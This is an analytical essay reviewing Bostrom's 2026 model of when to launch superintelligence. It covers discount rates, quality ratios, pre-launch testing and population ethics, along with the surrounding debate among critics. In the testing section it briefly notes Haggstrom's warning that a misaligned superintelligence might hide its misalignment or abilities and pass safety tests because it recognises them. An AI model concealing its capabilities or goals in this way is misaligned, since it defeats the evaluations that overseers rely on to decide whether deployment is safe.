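Risk falls by 9.5 percentage points in the first 16 months, but by only 2.4 over the next five years. From this version on, the main tables also include a 3% discount rate, a quality ratio of 2 and some risk aversion. With those settings, the best pause is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5%, about 16 months if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more.

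Each of these pauses ends exactly when one of the periods in the table does, so the 16-month recommendation comes from Bostrom's guess that rapid progress would last 16 months. He offers no evidence for that length, or for the 70% and 25%. The general pattern seems plausible, since engineers usually learn more from a machine than from plans for one. But if the most productive period lasted three years, the best pause would probably be longer too.

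He then lets people speed up development as well as pause before the launch. Suppose the system would normally take ten years to build, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and a launch today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone. The best plan is to skip the ten years, if that is possible, and then pause for 16 months. This gives up a decade of slow safety progress to reach the period of fast progress sooner. The risk at launch is 26%, compared with 16% if people take the ten years and then pause for the same 16 months.

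In this scenario, the case for rushing development depends on a death rate that is too high for the first decade. With deaths at 1 in 40 a year, an expected 5.9 billion of the people alive today would enjoy life after the launch under the fast plan, and 5.3 billion under the slow plan. With projected deaths, the slow plan does better, with 6.3 billion against 6.1 billion. Adding back Bostrom's discount rate, quality ratio and risk aversion makes the two plans about equal.

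Death rates could also change by the time the system is ready. Bostrom expects any sudden change to be for the worse, because AI that falls short of superintelligence could spread the means to make biological weapons or help start a major war. If the death rate doubled, the 16-month pause for a 20% starting risk would shrink to under seven months. Better medicine would justify a longer pause, even if people only expected it. If they were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, because most of them could expect to live that long. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though he admits it could postpone the best launch date considerably. The complaint is fair, given how many scenarios he works out for the rate of safety progress.

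### Testing before the launch

In the models above, people know how dangerous the system is, which is unrealistic. Another version starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%. Each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A single test does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. After every result, the researchers update their probabilities and decide whether to launch or keep working.

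Testing lets people choose the launch date in response to evidence instead of fixing it in advance. If the system is ready now and progress after the first 16 months is 5% a year, people who can't test do best to wait 3.9 years, whatever the true risk. With tests, they wait an average of 1.4 years if the true initial risk was 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Overall, testing raises the average wait from 3.9 years to just over five and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. When later progress is 10% a year, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the risk at launch. In both cases, testing leaves people about 3% better off on Bostrom's measure.

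Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. His model also assumes that more dangerous systems fail more often, which might not hold for a system that can recognise a test. In *Full speed ahead!*, an essay criticising Bostrom and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the Swedish statistician Olle Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment or its abilities. He is objecting to something Amodei said, but the point also applies to Bostrom's model. If the most dangerous systems were the best at passing tests, a run of good results could bring forward the launches that should wait.

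### Risk aversion, and priority for the old and sick

Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately, even though their average remaining lifespan would be the same as if they refused. To allow for this, Bostrom makes the value of a life rise more slowly than its length. In his middle case, value grows as length to the power of 0.74, a figure he takes from health economists' studies of how people value longer lives. With a 3% discount rate, a quality ratio of 2 and safety progress of 10% a year, this adjustment changes the best launch date from immediately to 1.1 years from now if the starting risk is 20%, and from 6.7 to 8.4 years from now if it is 50%.

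An exponent of 0.74 still implies a fairly bold attitude to risk. Someone with 40 years left would refuse a coin toss between death and 80 years, but would accept one between death and 103. The same exponent only lowers the limit from 97% to 93% when the choice is between now and never, without discounting. Haggstrom suspects that ordinary people, offered a life of 1,000 years, wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He has no survey to support this, but studies of choices between ordinary lifespans can't resolve the question either, because no participant was choosing between 40 years and 1,400.

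The best date also differs from person to person. If safety improves by 10% a year, the formula for p* implies that someone with a 10% chance of dying within a year should want a launch as soon as the risk is below 48%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes for everyone after the launch, so until they begin to age, they lose almost nothing by waiting. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose from a launch and more to gain.

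Many theories of social policy give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, and Bostrom argues that this would make the best launch date earlier. The old and sick can't wait for a safer launch, and poor people tend to have fewer years left than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations. But the effect depends on who counts as worst off. Old people's wish for speed gets more weight if having little time left is what makes someone badly off. If dying before about 70 is a misfortune and living much longer adds little, the young have the stronger claim, and Bostrom accepts that the best date would then be significantly later.

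He rejects this second view, which he calls the "full cup". He argues that old age seems to add little because it now comes with illness, loneliness and lost independence, which a successful launch might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to keep living, but the patients were considering one more year, not several hundred. He thinks love for relatives probably doesn't change much either way, since some people would delay the launch for their grandchildren and others would hurry it for their parents. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reader's summary of the paper, adds that politicians in Western countries tend to be old, which gives them a personal reason to rush.

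### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he advises readers of the web version not to fixate on the numbers. If he had to reduce the analysis to practical advice, it would be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable enough to launch, then be ready to slow down while they scale it up and deploy it.

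The reader's summary concludes that a pause could be useful but should probably be short. Haggstrom instead calls the paper a case for accelerating AI, and regards the restriction to people alive today as a "deniability clause". As he points out, immediate launch is the best choice in some of the tables even at a risk of 95%. In the undiscounted model, though, this happens only if safety work achieves nothing. With progress of just 0.1% a year, the best wait is 17 years. Haggstrom's criticism of the "swift" half of the slogan is stronger, because in the version where people can choose the speed of development, it is often best to reach the finished system years sooner.

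Bostrom is more cautious about pauses in practice than his tables are. He lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Among them:

- A pause that comes too early looks pointless, and people are less willing to pause when it would help.
- Development continues in secret, in less cooperative countries or in military programmes exempt from the rules.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
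- Enforcement requires a powerful system of control, which pushes the world towards totalitarianism.
- A temporary pause hardens into a permanent ban.

He doesn't estimate how likely any of these are, and he includes none of them in the models. Some, such as secret development, are ways a pause could fail, and have little bearing on whether a successful one would be worthwhile. The paper has no matching list of the risks of rushing to build the system. In the models, the only downside of faster development is losing the safety work that people would have done in the time saved. But it might also lead rivals to cut corners and leave safety teams less ready to use the finished system well. A fair test of "swift to harbor" would include those risks too.

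How a pause comes about matters as much as its length. Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it brings a greater risk of bureaucracy, militarisation and delay that continues after it stops helping. An international ban might reduce some of these risks if inspectors could verify it, but it would be the most likely of the three to become permanent, because development couldn't continue anywhere else.

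Bostrom's preferred form of pause may not last as long as he recommends. He puts the current lead at a few months, but most of the gains in his scenarios take 16 months to achieve. A leader with a four-month advantage could complete the first and fastest period of safety work, but would need its rivals' agreement to continue for another year. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, the two countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres were idle.

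## How a discount rate moves the launch date in the 2026 model

Bostrom's undiscounted model gives a year of life in 2300 the same weight as a year in 2027. He then lets people discount their own later years at a fixed annual percentage. In his first discounted tables, this delays the launch, although under the break-even rule it should bring the launch forward, since discounting is one of the things that reduce the value of the launch while people wait. Whether discounting delays the launch or brings it forward depends on how much better life would be afterward, as well as how much longer.

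### When a launch only makes life longer

Suppose that a year after the launch is as good as a year before it. Without discounting, a successful launch is worth 1,400 years to the average person and never launching is worth 40, a ratio of 35 to 1. At a discount rate of 3%, the 1,400 years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years and the 40 are worth about 18, so the ratio falls to less than 2 to 1. More than 95% of the discounted value of a successful launch comes from the first century after it.

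Discounting reduces the weight of the danger much less, because someone who dies at the launch loses the years immediately ahead, which still count almost in full. So the highest risk worth taking in a choice between launching now and never launching drops from 97% without discounting to 61% at a rate of 1.5%, 44% at 3% and 32% at 5%.

When people can choose the date, discounting changes the model in only a few places. With ρ for the discount rate, the expected value of a launch at time t is

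E(t) = (1 − e^(−(m₀+ρ)t))/(m₀ + ρ) + e^(−(m₀+ρ)t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/(m₁ + ρ)

As before, m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after the launch, p₀ is the starting risk and r is the continuous rate of safety progress. The risk at which to stop waiting, and the time it takes to get there, are

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r)

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + ρ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

A higher discount rate ρ lowers p*, the highest risk people will accept at launch, so they wait for a safer launch. Impatience doesn't make them launch sooner, because a year of waiting is as good as a year after the launch and doesn't carry the launch's risk.

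These are some of the best waits from Bostrom's tables:

| Yearly safety progress | Starting risk | No discounting | 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 1.7 years | 2.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.0 years |
| 1% | 50% | none | 3 years | 29 years | 56 years |
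| 1% | 80% | 14 years | 50 years | 76 years | 103 years |
| 0.1% | 80% | none | 300 years | 612 years | 917 years |

The discount rate affects the launch date mainly when safety improves slowly, because reaching even a slightly lower acceptable risk then takes decades. At 1% progress a year, a 3% discount rate lowers the acceptable risk, p*, from 69% to 37%, and cutting the actual risk from 50% to 37% takes 29 years. If safety improves quickly, the discount rate hardly matters, because the launch comes within a few years anyway.

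The longest waits are an artefact of the model's constant death rate. If one person in 40 died every year regardless of age, about 2,000 of the people alive today would still be living in 612 years. In reality they would all be dead by then, so for them a 612-year wait is the same as never launching.

Bostrom concludes that discounting "rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high", but his tables show long delays more often than this suggests. Without discounting, the best choice is to wait at least 29 years, or never launch, in four of the 49 combinations of starting risk and safety progress. At a 3% discount rate, which he calls medium, this is true of twelve. All twelve combine a starting risk of at least 50% with safety progress of 1% a year or less, which he may consider unlikely.

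Discounting also means that the length of life after the launch barely affects the best launch date. One reader complained that if Bostrom had picked a million or a billion years instead of 1,400, immediate launch would have been the model's result in all but extreme cases. Bostrom replied that this isn't true of his fuller models, which include discounting and risk aversion. Discounting alone supports his reply. At a rate of 3%, with a 50% starting risk and 10% safety progress, letting people live forever shortens the best wait only from 11.3 years to 11.1.

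### How impatient people are about their own lives

The usual objection to pure time preference is that it lets living people discount the interests of others who have no say. That objection has less force here because everyone in the model is already alive, and the discount applies to their own later years. But 3% is still a strong preference over a lifespan of centuries. It makes a year of life now worth about 400 times as much as an equally good year two centuries from now, and even someone who would spend a pension early might not endorse that.

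Measured impatience is a poor guide to the right rate, because much of it may not be pure time preference. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares timing decisions in biology, economics and machine learning, derives a general rule much like the break-even rule. The best time to stop waiting is when the reward's growth rate has fallen to the discount rate. The paper also breaks the discount rate into parts, including the chance of dying, the chance that something interrupts the plan or spoils the reward, and uncertainty about the reward's size. The chance of dying is far too small on its own to explain how impatient people are.

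Bostrom's model already counts the chance of dying and the chance that the launch fails. The impatience people show in ordinary choices partly reflects some of those risks, so using it as the discount rate ρ would count them twice. That is a reason to take his 1.5% table at least as seriously as the 3% table in the main text.

### When life after the launch is also better

A successful launch might bring better health, more wealth and more free time as well as a longer life. Bostrom represents this with a quality ratio, here called k. If k is 2, a year after the launch is twice as good as a year before it. The risk at which to stop waiting becomes

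p* = (m₀ + ρ − (m₁ + ρ)/k)/(m₀ + ρ + r)

With a 50% starting risk and 10% safety progress, the best waits are:

| Quality ratio | No discounting | 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| 1.23 | 9.3 years | 9.3 years | 9.3 years | 9.3 years |
| 2 | 9.2 years | 7.7 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 | 9.1 years | 6.0 years | 4.1 years | 2.4 years |

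These figures come from recalculating with his formula, and they match his tables wherever he gives a result.

Without discounting, the quality of life after launch barely affects the launch date, because 1,400 years of life already outweigh the wait. Quality matters much more at a 3% discount rate. If life after launch is only longer, raising the rate from zero to 3% delays the launch by two years and lowers the risk at launch from 18.6% to 15.1%. If life is also ten times as good, the same change brings the launch forward by five years and raises the risk from 19.1% to 32.4%.

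The reason is clearest for someone so impatient that only the present moment counts. If launching carries a risk p, it gives them a 1 − p chance of a life k times as good, while not launching gives them an ordinary life for certain. They launch if k(1 − p) is greater than 1, or equivalently if p is below 1 − 1/k. If k is 1, they accept no risk, because launching would not improve their present moment. If k is 10, they accept a risk of up to 90%.

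### The turning point

Bostrom says that discounting speeds up the launch when the quality gap is "sufficiently large", but he doesn't say how large. The answer follows from his formula, though the derivation here is new and not his. The formula for p* can be rearranged as a weighted average of two levels of risk:

- the risk at which someone who doesn't discount would launch, (m₀ − m₁/k)/(m₀ + r), with a weight of m₀ + r;
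- the risk at which the completely impatient person would launch, 1 − 1/k, with a weight of ρ.

Raising the discount rate moves p* towards the second level. It therefore brings the launch forward if the impatient person would accept more risk than the patient one:

1 − 1/k > (m₀ − m₁/k)/(m₀ + r)

Multiplying out and solving for k gives

k > 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r

The turning point is 1 plus the fall in the death rate divided by the continuous rate of safety progress. With Bostrom's death rates and 10% safety progress, it is 1 + 0.0243/0.1054, or about 1.23. It doesn't depend on the starting risk or the discount rate, so the waits in the second row of the table are all the same.

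A ratio of 1.23 is a low threshold. Someone who thinks average health makes life today 80% as good as it would be in perfect health would put the ratio at 1.25 before counting any other improvement. At the UN's more realistic death rate of 0.77% a year, the threshold falls to about 1.07. With the previous section's projected deaths in place of Bostrom's constant rate, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best wait from 16 years to 18 at a quality ratio of 1, and shortens it from more than 15 years to less than 7 at a ratio of 10. Fewer people die during the wait than Bostrom assumes, so impatience makes up more of the case for hurrying.

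The turning point is higher when safety improves more slowly. It is 3.4 when safety improves by 1% a year and about 25 at 0.1%, so the same quality ratio can be above or below it depending on the rate of progress. With a quality ratio of 2 and a starting risk of 80%, raising the discount rate from zero to 5% shortens the best wait from 13.7 years to 10.1 if safety improves by 10% a year, but lengthens it from 13 years to 31 if safety improves by 1%. When progress is slow, people who don't discount launch at a high risk because waiting for it to fall further would take too much of their lives. An impatient person with a quality ratio of 2 won't launch at a risk above 50%.

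In this model, a higher discount rate can favour an earlier or a later launch, depending on how good life after the launch is expected to be and how fast safety is expected to improve.

### Why an even better future hardly changes the date

One might expect that a good enough future would justify an immediate launch at almost any risk. In this model it doesn't, as long as safety is improving. With a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress, the risk at which to launch rises with the quality ratio, but soon levels off:

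| Quality ratio | Launch once risk falls to | Best wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1% | 11.3 years |
| 2 | 24.7% | 6.7 years |
| 10 | 32.4% | 4.1 years |
| No limit | 34.3% | 3.6 years |

The last row is the limit in the break-even rule, (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r), where the value of life after the launch cancels out. A higher ratio shortens the wait only by reducing the relative weight of ordinary life before the launch, so once that weight is negligible, raising the ratio further has almost no effect. Bostrom remarks that a future 1,000 or 10,000 times as good as the present would give much the same dates as a more modest improvement.

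The rate of safety progress has a much larger effect on this limit, which is 85% at 1% progress and 7% at 50% progress. So instead of describing how wonderful the future could be, people who argue for an early launch would do better to show that waiting won't make the launch much safer.

### If ordinary death rates fall first

Discounting matters most if people stop dying for other reasons. Bostrom considers a medical breakthrough that arrives just as the system is ready and immediately cuts the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year, the same as after a successful launch. He uses the version of the model with a burst of safety progress once the system exists, a quality ratio of 2 and some risk aversion. If the system is ready now and progress after the first 16 months is 5% a year for five years and then 2%, the best pauses are:

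| Starting risk | Death rate of 1 in 40, 3% discounting | Death rate of 1 in 1,400, 3% | Death rate of 1 in 1,400, 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18 years | 34 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 25 years | 41 years |

At a starting risk of 20%, the breakthrough removes almost all ordinary deaths but doesn't change the length of the best pause. Bostrom gives two reasons. Most of the safety gains come early, so a longer pause would add little, and a 3% discount rate outweighs the remaining mortality. That rate is 42 times the new death rate. Halving it makes the best pause roughly four times as long.

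Without discounting, the pause would be far longer. Bostrom doesn't give that case, but his formula implies a wait of more than 80 years if the starting risk is 20%, even without risk aversion. With almost nobody dying, people would have little reason to accept more than about a 2% chance of losing everything.

At a 3% discount rate, the longest pause in his table is 26 years, for a system with a 99% starting risk. At 1.5%, the longest is 43 years. His remark that slower ageing might make it sensible to launch in 50 years therefore fits only someone who discounts very little. He also notes that even if nobody died of causes other than AI, launching without an extremely long delay could still be best, provided that life after the launch is much better, people discount appreciably and safety keeps improving.

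This case also separates two reasons to hurry that the main model combines: saving people who would otherwise die, and giving people better lives sooner. The first is urgent for the people who would be saved, however much or little they discount the future. If nobody is dying, the hurry comes almost entirely from the second, and risking eight billion lives is much harder to justify.

### "Not today"

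Exponential discounting, which takes off a fixed percentage each year, has the advantage of keeping plans stable. If waiting four years is best today, waiting three will be best a year from now, provided nothing unexpected happens. But people often discount hyperbolically, which means they discount the next few moments much more steeply than later ones. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a machine learning paper, compares a hyperbolic rule with an exponential one that cuts a reward's weight by 20% at every step. The hyperbolic rule cuts it by half over the first step but by only 9% over the tenth.

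Bostrom suggests in a footnote that hyperbolic discounting could extend a pause indefinitely. His example is a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Exponential discounting would explain this only with a rate of around 50% a minute. When the launch date arrives, people might likewise think "not today", set a new date, and do the same when that date comes.

An example shows how this could happen. Suppose people experience the danger of a launch as a loss of 10 in the year it happens, and each year of waiting loses them 6 in benefits they would have enjoyed later. They give full weight to anything this year and half weight to anything after that. Launching now feels like a loss of 10, launching next year feels like a loss of 8 (half of 10 plus half of 6), and launching in two years feels like a loss of 11 (half of 10 plus half of 12). So they sincerely plan to launch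 next year. When next year comes, they face the same choice and postpone again. After two postponements, they have lost 12 in benefits to avoid a loss of 10.

The people in the example can keep postponing forever only if the danger stays high. If safety progress stalls, they never launch. If safety work removes a tenth of the danger every year, they launch after six postponements. That is still six years too late, because by their own long-term standards they should have launched at once.

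Hyperbolic discounting can delay a launch or bring it forward, depending on how soon the benefits follow the danger. In Bostrom's formal model, life improves as soon as a launch succeeds. If it became ten times as good and the risk of catastrophe were 50%, the coming year would be five times as good on average with a launch as without one, so people who discounted hyperbolically would launch earlier than they had planned. Bostrom's worry that they would keep postponing the launch is more convincing if the benefits take years to arrive, which seems likely for medicine at least, or if people fear the launch itself more than they value what comes after it.

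Decision-makers can keep postponing a launch without being inconsistent. Bostrom points out that the people in control might always be neither very old nor very sick, and so have good personal reasons to wait for decades. By the time the launch date arrives, others of a similar age may have replaced them, with the same reasons for delay. Suppose decision-makers have a 0.2% chance of dying each year, don't discount, and expect life after the launch to be longer but no better. If the risk starts at 50% and safety progress is 10% a year, their best wait is 35 years, compared with 9.4 for Bostrom's average person. Successors with the same death rate would also wait until the risk fell to about 1%, however many older people died in the meantime.

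Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless delay, because one of them would launch. He is more concerned about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over the launch date.

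## The dispute over counting only people alive today

Every launch date in Bostrom's 2026 model depends on leaving out people who have not been born. When he posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who worry about AI, much of the argument was about this choice. His critics thought it settled the answer in advance, while his defenders thought an analysis that counted people alive today was overdue.

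### Why leave future people out?

The case for the person-affecting view is that if humanity dies out, the billions of people who might have lived are not made worse off, because they never exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the intuition as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On this view, a child nobody has conceived has no claim to be conceived in the way that a woman who needs an operation has a claim on her doctors. People who reject this may have to accept that creating new happy people is sometimes a more pressing duty than helping existing people.

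Neutrality about new people has its own difficulties. Suppose a couple are indifferent between having no child and having a child with a decent life, and plan to have the child. They would pay £1,000 to make the child's life better. But they are also indifferent between having this happier child and having none, so before conceiving they would accept £500 to drop the plan. They end up with no child, which they considered just as good as their original plan, but they are £500 poorer. A defender can reply that a couple who expected the £500 offer would behave differently, and some versions of the view avoid the problem. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that every theory of population ethics, including neutrality's rivals, must give up at least one principle that looks hard to deny.

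In his replies to readers, Bostrom defends counting only people alive today on mostly political grounds. He argues that voters and governments give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now, and not much to living people in other countries. They spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for the present population, and they often leave later generations with large debts. One critic answered that governments plan decades ahead on climate and expect to contain nuclear waste for centuries. The critic added that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. Bostrom replied that governments follow no single moral view, but that "benefit current citizens" describes them less badly than "benefit all possible future people equally".

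Both can be right, because people can care less about future people and still care a great deal about extinction. Another commenter pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. This evidence counts against the idea that most people share the priorities of *Astronomical Waste*, but it doesn't show that they would give extinction no weight beyond the deaths it causes, which the 2026 model assumes.

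One reader welcomed the paper for saying that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of people now alive, including LessWrong's own readers and their parents, by delaying medical progress. They thought the forum preferred to avoid this point. They admitted that their case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. But they would reject the argument from future lives even at a higher risk, because once 10^23 possible people count, the living count for almost nothing in comparison.

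Another reader objected to the word "harm", arguing that a factory that gives someone cancer harms them, but a scientist who retires a year before finding the cure does not. The first reader replied that a pause is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head, since a government would be forcibly stopping people who wanted to help. That distinction is fair for a legal ban, but it doesn't apply to a developer that decides to wait. Bostrom's model counts the deaths equally in both cases.

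Barnett reaches a similar position for a different reason. He sets the far future aside because nobody can predict it. Hardly anyone, he says, would accept a devastating war because of a calculation that it would do more good than harm over the next billion years. This is a good reason to distrust claims about distant effects, but not to ignore a child born in 2030, whose prospects are about as predictable as a living toddler's. His argument therefore supports a short horizon that still counts people born in the next few years. He also has a stake in the matter, having cofounded an AI startup, as he mentions in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*.

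### Whether the paper makes its assumption clear

The most persistent critic in the discussion thought that basing policy only on the welfare of living people was about as reasonable as basing it on what someone should do if they want to survive and don't mind killing others. The critic's main complaint, though, was that the paper often states its results without saying that they hold only if one accepts this restriction. The abstract, for example, states without qualification that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette.

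Bostrom asked whether he could have been more upfront about the assumption than by putting it in the title, which ends with "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". The critic said the title describes a different assumption, because existing people care about the future of humanity. Someone who read only the title might expect the paper to include that concern.

Bostrom also defended working out what follows from the restricted view. He doesn't claim that the view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered, but he thinks it might be part of a more plausible view, and that the parts are easier to study separately. In earlier papers, he had worked out what follows from counting everyone who might ever live, which is even further from how governments behave, and he asked whether critics should condemn those papers too. The critic replied that Bostrom argued for his moral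 assumptions in the earlier papers, but in this one he doesn't examine how plausible his assumptions are.

The critic has the stronger argument, although the paper openly states its restriction to people alive today in the title, the abstract and the section on method. It does not estimate how much the results would change without that restriction. Its introduction also lists humanity's long-term survival among the benefits of a successful launch, but its models leave out both that benefit and the corresponding loss if the launch fails.

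### Children, grandchildren and the end of the world

Other critics accept that only living people count but argue that the model leaves out much of what those people want. It measures only the length and quality of their own lives, but they also want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and they may want to live in a world they can understand.

Bostrom answered the point about understanding the world by noting that most people already don't understand how most technology works, and that AI could be good at explaining things. He answered the point about children by repeating the paper's argument that love for the young and love for the old support opposite conclusions. He conceded that the desire for the world to continue belonged in the analysis he had put off.

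The argument about the young and the old works only for relatives who are already alive. Haggstrom points out that it offers nothing to someone who cares about future generations, because no one in those generations is alive to care back. Growiec and Prettner observe that having children partly insures people against their own deaths, but not against extinction. A grandmother who dies of cancer in 2030 leaves a family behind, but if an AI launch kills everyone that year, her family dies too, and nothing she hoped would outlast her does.

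In the example from the first section, with an extinction risk at launch of 20%, safety progress of 10% a year and a death rate of 0.77%, the best wait for people alive today was nine years. If each of them also cares about humanity's survival as much as about their own life after the launch, and this wish still counts if they die first, the best wait rises to about 15 years. If the wish is only a tenth as strong, the best wait is 10 years. These are new calculations, and nobody has good data on how strong the wish is. They show that counting only living people can still support a much longer pause, if their hopes for others count as well as their own welfare.

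Haggstrom also objects that the paper never mentions consent, an omission he finds "shockingly elitist". He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree to a launch, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. When a reader made a related point about the surgery analogy, Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. That is true, but with AI, one party's decision exposes everyone else to the risks. Even a perfect calculation of average benefit wouldn't establish whether a developer was entitled to act on it.

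### Killing most people so that a few live longer

In the version of the model where people must launch now or never, a launch raises life expectancy even at a 97% risk of extinction. Bostrom notes in a footnote that this percentage could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader responded with the example of a deal that kills 97% of people for certain and gives the other 3% another 1,400 years. Average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42 (3% of 1,400), so the deal is worthwhile by the model's measure, though most people would find it monstrous.

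The reader then argued that an AI launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse than the deal. The deal would leave about 250 million survivors who could have children and rebuild, whereas the launch would probably leave nobody. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore prefer the deal, and anyone who considers the deal monstrous should consider the launch monstrous too.

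Bostrom pointed to his later, fuller models and gave two reasons to distinguish the cases. Killing people at random may be worse than letting technological progress continue, even if the consequences are the same. And although a lottery gives everyone an equal chance, it produces very unequal outcomes, which bothers some egalitarians.

The reader answered that the later models have the same problem at lower percentages. With a 50% starting risk and safety progress of 5% a year, the best time to launch under the undiscounted model is when the risk has fallen to 32%. A deal equivalent to launching at that risk would kill about 2.7 billion people for certain.

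Bostrom's reply about inequality is stronger than his reply about killing and allowing death. People often accept a shared risk when they would refuse to sacrifice an identifiable group, and this isn't obviously a confusion. The distinction between killing and allowing death fits a government that declines to ban AI, but not a company that switches on a system it believes has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. Neither reply answers the reader's main point, that extinction is worse than the same expected number of deaths with survivors. A model that counts only the length and quality of living people's own lives leaves out that difference.

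Counting only people alive today can also hide risks to those people. One commenter worried about a future in which the powerful control advanced AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If 1,400 years of servitude were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, each percentage point of servitude risk would be as bad for living people as two percentage points of extinction risk. The models omit this outcome because they include only two, a long life or immediate death.

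### From model to slogan

An early commenter predicted that people would quote the paper informally in favour of acceleration and retreat to its careful wording when challenged, a tactic philosophers call a motte-and-bailey. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said it had happened with much of his other work. He added that he had no particular talent for staying on message, and that trying harder to do so might remove whatever value his writing had.

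The prediction soon came true. In *Import AI 445*, an issue of his widely read newsletter, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic put the paper under a heading that says superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it" (Clark 2026). Clark reports the paper's doubts about pauses and its advice to slow down near the end, and suggests his own objection, that timing a late pause is like catching a falling knife. But he does not mention that the models give future generations no weight. His reading was sympathetic, while another newsletter, thezvi's *AI #156 Part 2*, listed the paper under "A Very Bad Paper".

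Haggstrom thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for summaries that drop the paper's caveats, because a researcher chooses which analysis to publish first, and the postponed one may come too late to matter. He says the thought of policymakers getting hold of the paper gives him nightmares. Philosophers routinely explore views they don't hold, so it seems harsh to blame an author for such summaries. But Bostrom expected the misreading, and a single table showing the same launch dates with future people included would have made the paper much harder to misread.

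### Three ways of limiting who counts

Counting only people alive today, a view philosophers call presentism, is one of several ways to discount future lives. Necessitarianism also counts people who will exist whatever anyone decides. A more moderate position counts all future people but gives them less weight.

During a five-year pause starting now, about 660 million children would be born and roughly 330 million people would die. If the risk at launch starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, it would be about 12% when the pause ends. A launch at that point would carry almost 80 million expected deaths of children under five. A presentist who evaluates the pause today counts neither those deaths nor the long lives the children would gain if the launch succeeded. Five years later, the same presentist would count both, because the children would then be alive.

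Necessitarianism mostly doesn't fix this, because it counts only people who will exist whatever is decided, and the existence of children born during a pause depends on the decision. An immediate launch might kill everyone before they could be born, and even a successful one would change people's lives so much that different children would be born. Necessitarianism therefore adds future children to the count only if they are born before the decision takes effect. If nobody could launch for five years anyway, the 660 million people born in the meantime would count in deciding whether to pause for another five. But they could gain from a success as well as lose from a failure, so including them barely changes the best launch date.

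If each of the 660 million children is given a weight of, say, 10%, together they count as much as 66 million people alive today, whether or not the choice affects which of them are born.

The difference is greater for extinction. A presentist counts extinction as the loss of 8.3 billion people's remaining lives, and would count universal infertility as no loss if the living didn't mind. A necessitarian has to agree, because when one of the options is extinction, no future person exists under every option. Someone who gives future people a 10% weight and expects 132 billion births over the next thousand years adds the equivalent of 13.2 billion lives, which more than doubles the loss.

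### Who people are and when they live

Presentism, which ignores future people, differs from discounting, though it can look like an extreme form of it. Discounting depends on when a benefit or harm occurs, while presentism depends on who receives it.

If a fire in 2100 injures an 80-year-old born in 2020 and a 40-year-old born in 2060, someone who discounts at 3% a year gives both injuries 11% of their full weight, because they happen on the same day. A presentist who doesn't discount gives the older victim's injury full weight and the younger victim's none. The contrast is sharper with very long lives. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, a year that someone now alive spends in good health in 3026 counts as much as this year, while the first year of a child born in 2030 counts for nothing.

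The usual arguments for discounting future years don't support counting only people alive today, or vice versa. Impatience might explain why people care less about the year 3026, but not why they should care about only some of the people alive then. The idea that possible people have no claims gives no reason to discount the later years of people who already exist. Bostrom's discounted tables make both assumptions, so a reader who rejects either one can't use the dates without adjusting them.

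### How a tiny weight takes over

Giving future people a small weight could work as a compromise between presentism and the total view, depending on how many future people there might be.

Let P be the population at launch, assumed constant at 8.3 billion, and F the number of people born later if humanity survives. Each future person has a weight w, where a person alive today has a weight of 1. With m for the death rate, x for the background extinction risk and s(t) for the chance of surviving the launch, the value of a launch after t years is proportional to

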